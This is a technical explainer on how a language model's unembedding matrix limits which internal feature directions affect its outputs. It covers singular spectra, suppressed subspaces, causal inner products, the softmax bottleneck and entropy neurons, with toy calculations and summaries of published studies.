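# How far the unembedding matrix limits which internal features can affect a language model's behaviour

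## How an internal state becomes a word, and what "inert" could mean

The unembedding matrix is the last set of learned weights in a language model. It converts the model's final internal state, a list of a few thousand numbers, into one score for every word or word-piece the model can produce, and those scores determine what comes next. The matrix is fixed once training ends, and some changes in the internal state alter the scores far more than others. Researchers have found many directions in that state that correspond to something meaningful, such as the sentiment of a passage or the harmfulness of a request. If the matrix hardly responds to such a direction, the direction has little direct effect on the scores, but whether it can influence the model's behaviour depends on how the rest of the model uses it and on what counts as influence.

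### From token to score

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vector for each token in the text. Every layer then reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for this running total, which at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. If h_l is the state at one position after l layers, then

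h_(l+1) = h_l + block(h_l)

Some newer designs complicate this. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), for example, studies models with "hyper-connections", which carry several residual streams side by side instead of the single stream in an ordinary transformer.

A block has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves between positions. Each attention head gives every position j, up to and including the current position i, a weight a_ij, and adds to the stream at i the sum

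Σ_j a_ij W_OV h_j

The weights come from comparing states. The head computes h_i · W_QK h_j for each j, divides by a constant and rescales the results so that they sum to one. W_QK therefore controls which positions the head attends to, and W_OV controls what it copies from them. The second part of the block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that in modern models both parts normalise their input first.

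After the last layer, L, comes one more normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix W_U then gives the scores, called logits:

logits = W_U norm(h_L)

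W_U has one row per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised state, which is large when the two vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Xu (2026) points out in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect them. The system picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Next time, attention can draw on the states at all the earlier positions as well as on the new token.

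Because h_L is a sum and W_U is linear, the logits are also a sum. If the scale of the final normalisation is held constant, each head and each MLP directly adds its own term to every token's score. Later layers can also read whatever a layer adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues measured these connections between layers with "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix, which does not involve W_U. They also observed that in large models the embedding and unembedding vectors occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for layers to pass information to one another.

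Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In models that learn two separate matrices, *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal, so a direction that clearly represents a word in the embedding may contribute little to that word's logit through W_U.

### Features as directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" broadly, to mean any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or change in the internal state. Researchers treat a feature as a direction when they pick a unit vector v and take its dot product with the internal state, h · v, as the amount of the feature present. The textbook example comes from older word-embedding models, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman",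 so the shared difference can serve as a gender direction.

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. Lee and colleagues collect examples, including the days of the week, which some transformers arrange in a circle. Because a circle spans two dimensions, the object to study in that case is a two-dimensional subspace. The same questions about the output apply to it, though there is slightly more to keep track of.

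The survey also separates three things people may mean when they call a concept linear: that the differences between matched pairs of inputs lie in one shared subspace, that a linear classifier can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that these coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles. Their proof models the network as a softmax over dot products between the state and the unembedding vectors, so it applies only to the state immediately before W_U. No such theorem exists for the middle layers, where a direction that is easy to measure may be a poor way to change behaviour.

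### A small matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes "how strongly the matrix responds" exact. Take a toy model with a two-dimensional state, no normalisation, and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| coffee | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| gravel | −4 | −4 |

Moving the state one unit along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" by about 2.83 each and lowers that of "gravel" by about 5.66, so the vector of logits changes by a length of 6.93. Moving it one unit along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, raises "tea" by 0.14, lowers "coffee" by 0.14 and leaves "gravel" unchanged, a change of length 0.2. These two diagonals are the singular directions of the matrix, and 6.93 and 0.2 are its singular values. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions like these, ranked by how far the matrix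 stretches them, whose effects on the output are also perpendicular. In symbols, W = U Σ Vᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions, the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, and the columns of U give the pattern of logit changes that each direction produces.

The toy matrix also shows why a small singular value is a weak reason to dismiss a direction. At the state (1, 1), "tea" and "coffee" tie with a logit of 4 each. The large step leaves them tied, while the small step moves the odds to about 57 to 43 in favour of "tea". How often real models depend on such small differences is an empirical question.

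No direction in the toy example has a singular value of exactly zero, and there is reason to expect the same of real models. A direction is invisible to W_U only if it is perpendicular to every token's row, so an exactly invisible direction exists only if all the rows happen to lie in a subspace smaller than the full state. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 rows and Qwen3-8B has 151,936, while the state in both models has only 4,096 dimensions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many dimensions reach the logits in six older open models. The estimate was within one of the full width for five of them, and 757 of 768 for the sixth, GPT-2 Small.

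Vocabulary alignment is therefore a matter of degree, and the boundaries between named regions are conventions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) calls the span of the near-zero singular directions an "effective null space". *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed cut-off, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, here called the dark subspace. Llama-3.1-8B has 205 such directions. A feature can lie partly inside the dark subspace. A random direction has, on average, 5% of its squared length there.

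### Present in the state, or used by the model

Four methods supply most of the evidence about what a direction does.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's internal state. If a linear probe can tell positive reviews from negative ones, the state carries that distinction, but the model may not use it. Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that probing accuracy gives no evidence either way about use, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) starts from that argument. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the stronger objection that a probe cannot, even in principle, detect a causal role, because it measures a correlation.

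To show use, a researcher has to change the state and watch the output. Ablation removes the component along v:

h ← h − (h · v)v

If the behaviour disappears, the model needed that component. Later layers can write the component back after a single removal, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the formula at every layer, with a random direction as a control. Setting a component to zero can also produce a state that the model never reaches on real text, so researchers often substitute the component's average value instead.

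A swap goes further in the same spirit and takes the value from another real input. If the state on input A has component p_A along v, and the state on input B has p_B, the swapped state is

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Each component is then one the model produced, although the combination may be new. Steering adds αv to h, where the experimenter chooses α, and tests whether the direction v is sufficient to cause a behaviour. Almost any direction will have some effect if α is large enough, so a steering result is most informative when α stays within the range of h · v on ordinary text.

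*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways interventions can fail. They can be incomplete, leaving some of the targeted information available to the model, or unselective, damaging other properties too. Later components may also compensate for an ablation, which makes the removed part look less important than it was.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a subtler way for a swap to mislead. Suppose one direction differs between inputs A and B but nothing downstream uses it, while a second, perpendicular direction could change the output but has the same value on both inputs. They call the first causally disconnected and the second dormant. Let v be the sum of the two, scaled to unit length, and let Δ be the difference between A and B along the disconnected direction. Then p_A − p_B equals Δ/√2, and the swap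 adds Δ/2 along each of the two directions. The output changes because the swap gives the dormant direction a value it had on neither input. An experimenter could easily conclude that v carries the feature, when in normal operation neither half of it does. Makelov and colleagues think swaps in the residual stream are less prone to this than swaps inside an MLP, but the possibility affects any claim that rests on a single successful swap.

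### Four meanings of "inert"

Someone who calls a direction inert may be making any of four claims.

In the weakest sense, which concerns only the direct readout, a direction v is inert if moving the last-layer state along it, with the normalisation scale held fixed, leaves the logits unchanged or shifts them all equally. Checking this requires only the model's weights. Since singular values are rarely exactly zero in practice, the claim usually holds only approximately. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, concludes that tests based on outputs will under-measure computation along directions with little readout. This leaves open how much such directions matter to the computation.

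A stronger claim is that the direction has no effect on the next token. Suppose an experimenter adds εv to the state at some middle layer. The final state then changes by

εv + (the resulting changes in the outputs of all later blocks)

and a poor direct readout disposes of only the first term. Even at the last layer there is a way round it, since a component that W_U suppresses still counts towards the scale by which the final normalisation divides everything else. It also matters whether "no effect" refers to the probabilities or to the token itself. When a system always takes the top-scoring token, a shift in the probabilities can leave the text untouched.

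A still stronger claim is that the direction affects no later token. Attention at later positions reads the states at earlier ones, so a change that doesn't affect the next word may still affect one a sentence later. No block reads h_L, so a change made after the last block can affect later text only by changing which token the system picks. A change made in a middle layer can also affect later text through attention. From here on, "behaviourally inert" means that changing a direction within its natural range alters neither the next token nor any later one.

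The strongest claim is that a direction has no effect in any context. Experiments can refute this but can't prove it, because a direction that does nothing on a thousand prompts may still have an effect on an input nobody tried. A proof has to show from the weights that every component that reads the stream discards the direction. This is true of one direction in a model that applies LayerNorm before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the state's entries, so adding the same number to all of them never affects the model's output. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so Llama and Qwen models, which use it, lack even this guaranteed case.

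## What the unembedding matrix passes on and what it suppresses

If the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, the logits depend linearly on the last state, so a short calculation gives exactly how much any change to that state directly affects them. The effect on the probabilities also depends on which tokens are already likely, so it can't be predicted from the singular values of the unembedding matrix alone.

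### How far the logits move

Let W be the unembedding matrix with the normalisation's learned weights multiplied into its columns, and let d be a change in the state after division by the fixed scale. Write d as a sum of singular directions v_i, with coefficients c_i and singular values s_i. Their effects on the logits are perpendicular, so Pythagoras gives

‖W d‖² = Σ_i s_i² c_i²

If d lies along a singular direction with singular value s, the logit vector moves a distance of s‖d‖. For any other d, the distance lies between ‖d‖ times the smallest singular value and ‖d‖ times the largest.

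No single logit can therefore move by more than s‖d‖, and the gap between two logits can change by at most √2 · s‖d‖. So if the top token's logit is m above the runner-up's, a step d with s‖d‖ below m/√2 cannot change which token ranks first.

These are worst cases, which arise only when the change falls on one or two tokens. A change of length 1 spread evenly over the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary moves each logit by less than 0.003. The singular value adds up the squared effects on all tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens are affected.

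### From logits to probabilities

Adding 1 to every logit in Llama-3.1-8B moves the logit vector a distance of 358 but doesn't change the probabilities. A large singular value of the unembedding matrix can come entirely from such a shift.

The singular values of an unembedding matrix can be misleading, as the tea, coffee and gravel matrix from the previous section shows. Its singular values are 6.93 and 0.2. Adding the vector (10, 0) to each of its three rows raises all three logits by ten times the state's first coordinate. The probabilities therefore stay the same for every state, but the singular values become about 18.1 and 4.7. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the singular values, as *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* does, fixes this problem.

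The correction can be large in real models. *Representational Capacity* describes a group of models whose token vectors typically have an average cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1) of 0.1 to 0.9. Nearly all of these models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If the matrix's rows have equal length, an average similarity of 0.5 means that about half of the sum of its squared singular values comes from the part that all rows share. This shared part changes every logit by the same amount, so it does not affect the probabilities.

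To measure the effect that remains, let p be the current probabilities and δ = W d the change in the logits. The new probability of token i is p_i e^(δ_i) divided by Σ_j p_j e^(δ_j). A standard measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Here it equals

KL = log Σ_j p_j e^(δ_j) − Σ_j p_j δ_j

For small δ the first term is approximately the mean of δ plus half its variance, both taken under p. The second term removes the mean, which leaves

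KL ≈ ½ Var_p(δ)

A token with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to this variance, no matter how much its logit changes. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the formula in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* to penalise steering vectors for their effect on the probabilities instead of for their length.

In the original toy matrix, the strong direction separates "gravel" from the two drinks, and the weak direction separates "tea" from "coffee". The table gives half the variance for a step of length 0.1 along each direction, starting from three states.

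| State | Tea | Coffee | Gravel | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.08 | 0.00007 |
| (1, 1) | 50% | 50% | 0.0003% | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.0006% | 0.0006% | 99.999% | 0.000004 | 0.000000001 |

When all three tokens are equally likely, the strong direction has 1,200 times the effect of the weak one, which is the square of the ratio between their singular values. At (1, 1), the weak direction has about 90 times the effect of the strong one, because "gravel" has almost no probability and a small step mainly shifts probability between "tea" and "coffee". At (−1, −1), one token is nearly certain, so a small step in either direction has almost no effect.

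This insensitivity holds only for small moves. Moving from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), along the strong direction, takes "gravel" from nearly impossible to nearly certain. A large enough move along a direction can therefore determine the output, even if small moves from the same starting state barely change the probabilities.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe the same dependence on context in real models. The covariance of the unembedding rows, with each row weighted by its token's current probability, gives the variance for every possible step. When a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, this covariance is close to zero in all but a few directions. In their example, only words like "father" and "uncle" are likely, so the covariance contains nothing that separates "father" from "mother". Their steering method uses this matrix to solve for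 a step, so it fails unless they add a small constant to the matrix. They report that this happens often.

Measurements also support the variance formula. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the depth of 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi predicted the KL from each change by carrying the change forward to the last state with a linear approximation of the later layers, then applying the variance formula. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

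For steps of any size there is a ceiling. Entesari and colleagues prove that the KL divergence never exceeds half the squared length of the logit change, so along a singular direction

KL ≤ ½ s²‖d‖²

If s‖d‖ is small, the direct effect is small in every context, but if s‖d‖ is large, the effect may be any size, including zero. A small s alone does not guarantee a small effect, because the state may vary so widely along that direction that s‖d‖ is still large.

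### Measured spectra

The two most detailed measurements of large models' singular values date from 2024, and they found different shapes.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop suddenly to almost zero around index 755 of 768. That leaves about thirteen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits, close to the eleven implied by Carlini and colleagues' estimate. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean can account for at most one of them, so training must have produced the others.

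One possible cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets parts of the state to zero and so encourages redundant storage of information. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* compares two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, that differ only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream. The version with dropout has generally lower singular values, and the difference is greatest among the ten or so smallest. One pair of small models is weak evidence, but it suggests that the size of the suppressed region depends on training choices that have little to do with what the model needs to represent.

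LLaMA2 has no comparable sharp drop in the middle of its spectrum. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found one dominant singular value in the 13-billion-parameter version, followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. The 7-billion and 70-billion versions look similar. Cancedda sets the cut-off for the dark subspace at 5%, which gives 256 of the 13-billion-parameter model's 5,120 directions. For LLaMA2 7B, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* takes the 40 smallest of 4,096 directions as the effective null space. Two features "in the null space" of their respective models may therefore differ a good deal in their direct effect.

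Even if the unembedding matrix had equal singular values, some changes would affect the output probabilities far more than others. Picozzi standardised the unembedding rows, which removes the matrix's own unevenness, and then measured the probabilities' sensitivity to each direction as KL divergence per squared unit of step. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, sensitivity fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank between ranks 2 and 80, so the second direction would be about forty times as sensitive as the eightieth. The remaining unevenness comes largely from the probabilities themselves, because a few tokens usually have most of the probability.

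### The token-frequency direction

Cancedda found that the position of each token's row along LLaMA2's dominant direction correlates closely with how common the token is. A step along this direction therefore shifts probability between common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, and rare ones.

This can matter a great deal when the leading candidates include both a common word and a rare one. When they are equally common, it hardly matters, and the direction with the largest singular value in the whole matrix behaves like the strong direction at (1, 1) in the toy example.

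*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* tested whether models make use of this kind of shift. It defines a frequency pattern over the logits, in which each token's value is the logarithm of its frequency in the training text minus the average of those logarithms. The experiment set individual neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M to their average activation and measured the change in loss. It then repeated this while keeping the logits' component along the frequency pattern at its original value. For some neurons, this removed a substantial part of the effect on loss, so that part must have come from the change along the frequency pattern.

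These neurons seem to adjust confidence. When Pythia 410M is unsure, its predictions move towards the overall frequencies of tokens, which is a reasonable guess in the absence of anything better. One neuron pushes the output that way when it is active, but it does so by lowering common tokens and raising rare ones. The likely explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. (Entropy neurons also adjust confidence, but they work through the normalisation scale.)

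In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) linked common tokens to both ends of the spectrum in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They calculated the state whose logits would best match the logarithms of the token frequencies, removed one singular direction from it at a time, and added up the changes in the logits of the 100 most common tokens. The changes were largest for the directions with the largest and smallest singular values. In Qwen, they also checked rare and randomly chosen tokens, which depended much less on these directions.

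Wu and colleagues' calculation shows that directions at both ends of W_U's spectrum produce logit changes that fall heavily on common tokens. It does not show that models keep a lot of information about those tokens in the directions that W_U almost suppresses. To find the state, Wu and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which divides the component along each direction by its singular value. Reading the state out multiplies by the same singular value, so the two cancel. The constructed state may therefore need a component along a weak direction that is far larger than any the model produces on real text.

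Common tokens are often among the likely ones, so a change concentrated on them adds more to the variance than a change of the same length spread over a hundred thousand unlikely tokens. Some of the smallest singular directions are concentrated on common tokens, so they probably affect the probabilities more than their singular values suggest.

Some evidence also comes from real states, though for a different task. Wu and colleagues used the final-layer states that Qwen2.5-0.5B produces for whole texts to compare and classify those texts. Removing the half of the directions with the smallest singular values raised the average score from 50.1 to 53.2, while removing the half with the largest lowered it to 47.5. In ordinary use, the states evidently have some component in the weakly read half, even if it makes texts harder to compare.

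### Orthogonality depends on the inner product

Whether two features are orthogonal, and how much of a feature lies in the dark subspace, depend on the inner product, which is the rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is only one of many inner products.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show why training might not favour the ordinary inner product. Multiplying every unembedding row by an invertible matrix A, and every final state by the inverse transpose of A, leaves every logit and therefore every probability unchanged. For example, one could double the first coordinate of every row and halve the first coordinate of every state. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions, although the angles between rows can differ. *The Linear Representation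 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

A direction is completely suppressed if every token's row has a dot product of exactly zero with it, and this remains true after any such change of coordinates. A small singular value, however, can change. In the toy matrix, a suitable A makes the two singular values equal and shrinks the states' variation along the weak direction to compensate. The model's behaviour is unchanged, but the weak direction can no longer be identified from the singular values.

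Real models are less flexible than this argument assumes. RMSNorm gives every state the same Euclidean length before the learned weights apply, and a general A would break that, so the singular values of a particular Llama model's unembedding matrix are not arbitrary. They describe how the matrix responds to steps of a given Euclidean length, but steps of the same length may not represent the same amount of meaning in every direction.

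Park, Choe and Veitch propose to choose the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as the language of a word and the gender it refers to can ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all such pairs orthogonal. To estimate it, they assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one separable concept tells you nothing about the other. Up to some remaining freedom in scale, this leads to

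⟨w, w′⟩ = wᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ w′

where Cov(w) is the covariance of the unembedding rows with every token counted equally. To find a steering vector for a concept, they average the differences between pairs such as "queen" and "king" and multiply by Cov(w)⁻¹. That multiplication divides the component along each singular direction of the centred matrix by the square of its singular value. A steering vector built in this way contains more of the weakly read directions than the difference between the words does.

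The formula is closely related to the variance formula. Under the matching rule for states, the squared length of a step is the variance of the logit changes it causes, with all tokens weighted equally. Park, Nief and colleagues' covariance is the same quantity with tokens weighted by their current probabilities. The causal inner product therefore describes how sensitive the output would be if the model gave every token the same probability, which it seldom does on real text.

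Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the differences between word pairs pointed in broadly the same direction. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but related ones, such as different verb endings, were not. When they added the male-to-female vector to the final state after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The same vector left the difference between the logits of "king" and "King" roughly constant.

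The orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that multiplying by the inverse covariance pushes almost all vectors towards orthogonality, whatever they mean. Using the same transformation on Gemma-2B, it finds that words for joy are nearly orthogonal to sadness, though one would expect them to point in the opposite direction. Made-up categories of unrelated words give much the same results as real ones, and so do the rows of an untrained matrix.

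The toy matrix illustrates the problem. The angle between the "tea"-"coffee" difference and the "tea"-"gravel" difference is 89 degrees under the ordinary dot product and 60 degrees under the causal inner product. The second angle would be 60 degrees for any three tokens in two dimensions, because the transformation always turns them into an equilateral triangle. This removes all the matrix's information about which two tokens are alike. With far more tokens than dimensions, the loss is not total, so related concepts can still group together, as Park, Choe and Veitch observed.

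This objection does not affect the steering results, because they do not depend on the orthogonality. Park, Nief and colleagues later described a limitation that does affect them. Holding the difference between two logits constant does not hold the tokens' probabilities constant, since every other logit also enters the softmax. When they added a vector in Gemma-3-4B that was meant to turn verbs into the third person, so that "maintain" would become "maintains", a good deal of probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to" during the change.

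### The softmax bottleneck

The small size of the state also limits which probability distributions a model can produce. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, is easily confused with the suppression of directions but is separate from it.

Suppose the state is a single number h and the logits of "tea", "coffee" and "gravel" are h, 0 and −h. "Tea" is the most likely word when h is positive, and "gravel" is the most likely when h is negative. No value of h makes "coffee" more likely than both, and its probability never exceeds one third. This limit exists even though the matrix suppresses nothing and the state's only direction has a strong effect on the output.

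Specifying an arbitrary distribution over Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary takes 128,255 independent numbers, but the last hidden state supplies at most 4,096. Entesari and colleagues steer a model by adding vectors to this state. Because of the limit, they generally can't reach the distribution that would best balance reward against distance from the original model.

Despite the bottleneck, more than 4,096 features can influence the output. A model may represent far more features than it has dimensions, and each of them can have a dot product with the token rows that is well away from zero. But their effects can't all be independent. Among any 4,097 feature directions, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, so its direct effect on the logits is the same weighted sum of their effects.

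Both limits apply to GPT-2 Small. Its unembedding matrix suppresses about thirteen directions, which reduces the dimensions available for expressing distributions from 768 to about 755. An arbitrary distribution over its 50,257 tokens would need 50,256. Losing the thirteen dimensions only slightly restricts what the model can express, but a feature that lies entirely within them loses nearly all of its direct effect on the logits.

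## How suppressed directions change the model's confidence

The calculations so far held the scale of the final normalisation fixed. In a running model, that scale depends on the length of the whole state, including the part that W_U maps close to zero. A feature in that part can therefore raise or lower the model's confidence in its next token, even if it favours no particular token.

### Dividing by a longer vector

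In a simple example, a model has a three-dimensional state, an RMSNorm without learned weights, and three tokens whose rows in W_U are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). Every row has a zero in the third place, so the third entry of the state doesn't contribute directly to any logit. RMSNorm divides the state (3, 0, 0) by the root mean square of its entries, √(9/3) ≈ 1.73. If the last layer adds 4 along the third axis, the state becomes (3, 0, 4), so its length rises from 3 to 5 and the divisor rises in proportion.

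| Final state | Divisor | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 1.73 | 1.73, 0, −1.73 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.03 | 0.53 |
| (3, 0, 4) | 2.89 | 1.04, 0, −1.04 | 0.68, 0.24, 0.08 | 0.82 |

The tokens keep their ranking, but their probabilities move closer together. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

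Wendler (2024), in *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*, gives a short derivation of the general case. Write the final state as r + n, where r is the part that W_U reads and n is the part it ignores. RMSNorm multiplies a state with d entries by √d and divides it by its length. Since W_U n = 0,

logits = √d · W_U r / √(‖r‖² + ‖n‖²)

Changing n therefore multiplies every logit by the same factor. Systems that sample text from a model often scale the logits too, by dividing them by a number called the temperature before the softmax. Adding 4 along the third axis has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 5/3.

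This formula depends on n only through its length. However many dimensions W_U ignores, at the last layer they can affect the output only through this one number, so two features with quite different meanings have the same effect if they change the length equally. Making n longer can bring the probabilities arbitrarily close to uniform, but removing n can sharpen them only so far. If n accounts for 5% of the state's squared length, removing it scales the logits up by only 2.6%.

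The effect of a small step along a suppressed direction depends on the state's existing component along that direction. Adding 0.3 along the third axis lengthens (3, 0, 0) by 0.5% but lengthens (3, 0, 4) by nearly 5%. Subtracting 0.3 from the third component of (3, 0, 4) shortens it and makes the model more confident. An experimenter who tests only small steps from a state with no component along the direction would wrongly conclude that the direction hardly matters.

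Real models follow the formula only approximately. The unembedding matrix's smallest singular values are rarely zero, so adding a vector in the effective null space still raises some tokens' logits slightly relative to others. LayerNorm also adds a learned offset after dividing. The offset's contribution to each logit stays constant while the rest of the logit shrinks, so two tokens with nearly equal logits can switch rank.

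### Entropy neurons

A neuron here means one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. It multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In 2023 Katz and Belinkov described neurons in GPT-2 whose output weights have an unusually large norm but contribute little to the logits directly through W_U. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and named them entropy neurons, because increasing their activation changed the output's entropy more than increasing the activation of other neurons did. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, gives the first full account of how they work.

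Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with long output weight vectors and low "logit variance". Training usually penalises large weights, so a long vector that did nothing for the model would tend to shrink. Logit variance is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and each token's row in W_U. A value near zero means that the neuron changes all token logits by about the same amount. They selected six neurons that met both criteria and found that all six write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

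To test whether entropy neurons act through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the total effect, which is the absolute change in the negative log-likelihood of the actual next token. They then made the same replacement while keeping LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect through W_U. The neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer could interfere. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which in some cases was only a small fraction of the total.

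The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, but its strength varied. Freezing the divisor removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, so most of the neurons' effect in those two families doesn't depend on the divisor. These percentages are rough because the direct effect and the effect through the divisor partly cancel when they change the NLL in opposite directions.

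### Repeated text

The best-studied use of entropy neurons is in repeated text. When a passage occurs twice, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and promote the token that came next there. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model's predictions were far more confident in the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

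One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer, became much more active. When the researchers capped its activation at its average over the first copy, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Two other neurons had a slight effect in the opposite direction. In natural text with a repeated six-token phrase, capping neuron 2378 reduced entropy by at most 20%, so the artificial repeats exaggerate its usual influence.

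The neuron seems to work as a hedge. Its activity slightly raises the NLL when the model is right and prevents very large values when the model is confidently wrong. Similarly, in the three-token example, the longer state raises the NLL by 0.20 if the top token is correct and lowers it by 1.18 if the bottom one is. Such a hedge lowers the average NLL only if the model would otherwise be overconfident.

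Stolfo and colleagues also identified part of what activates the neuron. When they forced the main induction head to attend to the first token of the text, as it usually does when inactive, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output on repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token comes next, so the neuron apparently responds to a general signal that the text is repeating. But adding the same average output during the first copy of the text had little effect, and the head's output does not activate the neuron directly, so other components must be involved.

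Information that the text is repeating affects the output through directions that the unembedding matrix, W_U, suppresses. The effect is a general reduction in the model's confidence.

### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons work by changing the scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale never changes. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. On filtered text, the resulting models' NLL was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm.

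Setting the three strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium to their average activations lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% and changed its NLL by 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed measurably, even though the neurons still had large output weights that pointed mostly into the effective null space. A control model that kept LayerNorm through the same further training showed a weaker effect than the original, so the training accounts for some of the reduction but not all of it.

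This is stronger evidence than freezing the divisor in a single calculation, because the whole model had time to adapt. But it covers only one old family of models, and the results varied within that family. Baroni and colleagues report that removing the top three neurons from the original GPT-2 XL moved confidence in the opposite direction from the change in the smaller models.

Entropy neurons also explain only part of a model's confidence. Removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 Medium overconfident, lowering its average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues tried to reproduce this in GPT-2 Small by disabling three entropy neurons in the control model. Its entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' NLL still differed by about 0.06, so removing LayerNorm must also harm the model in other ways.

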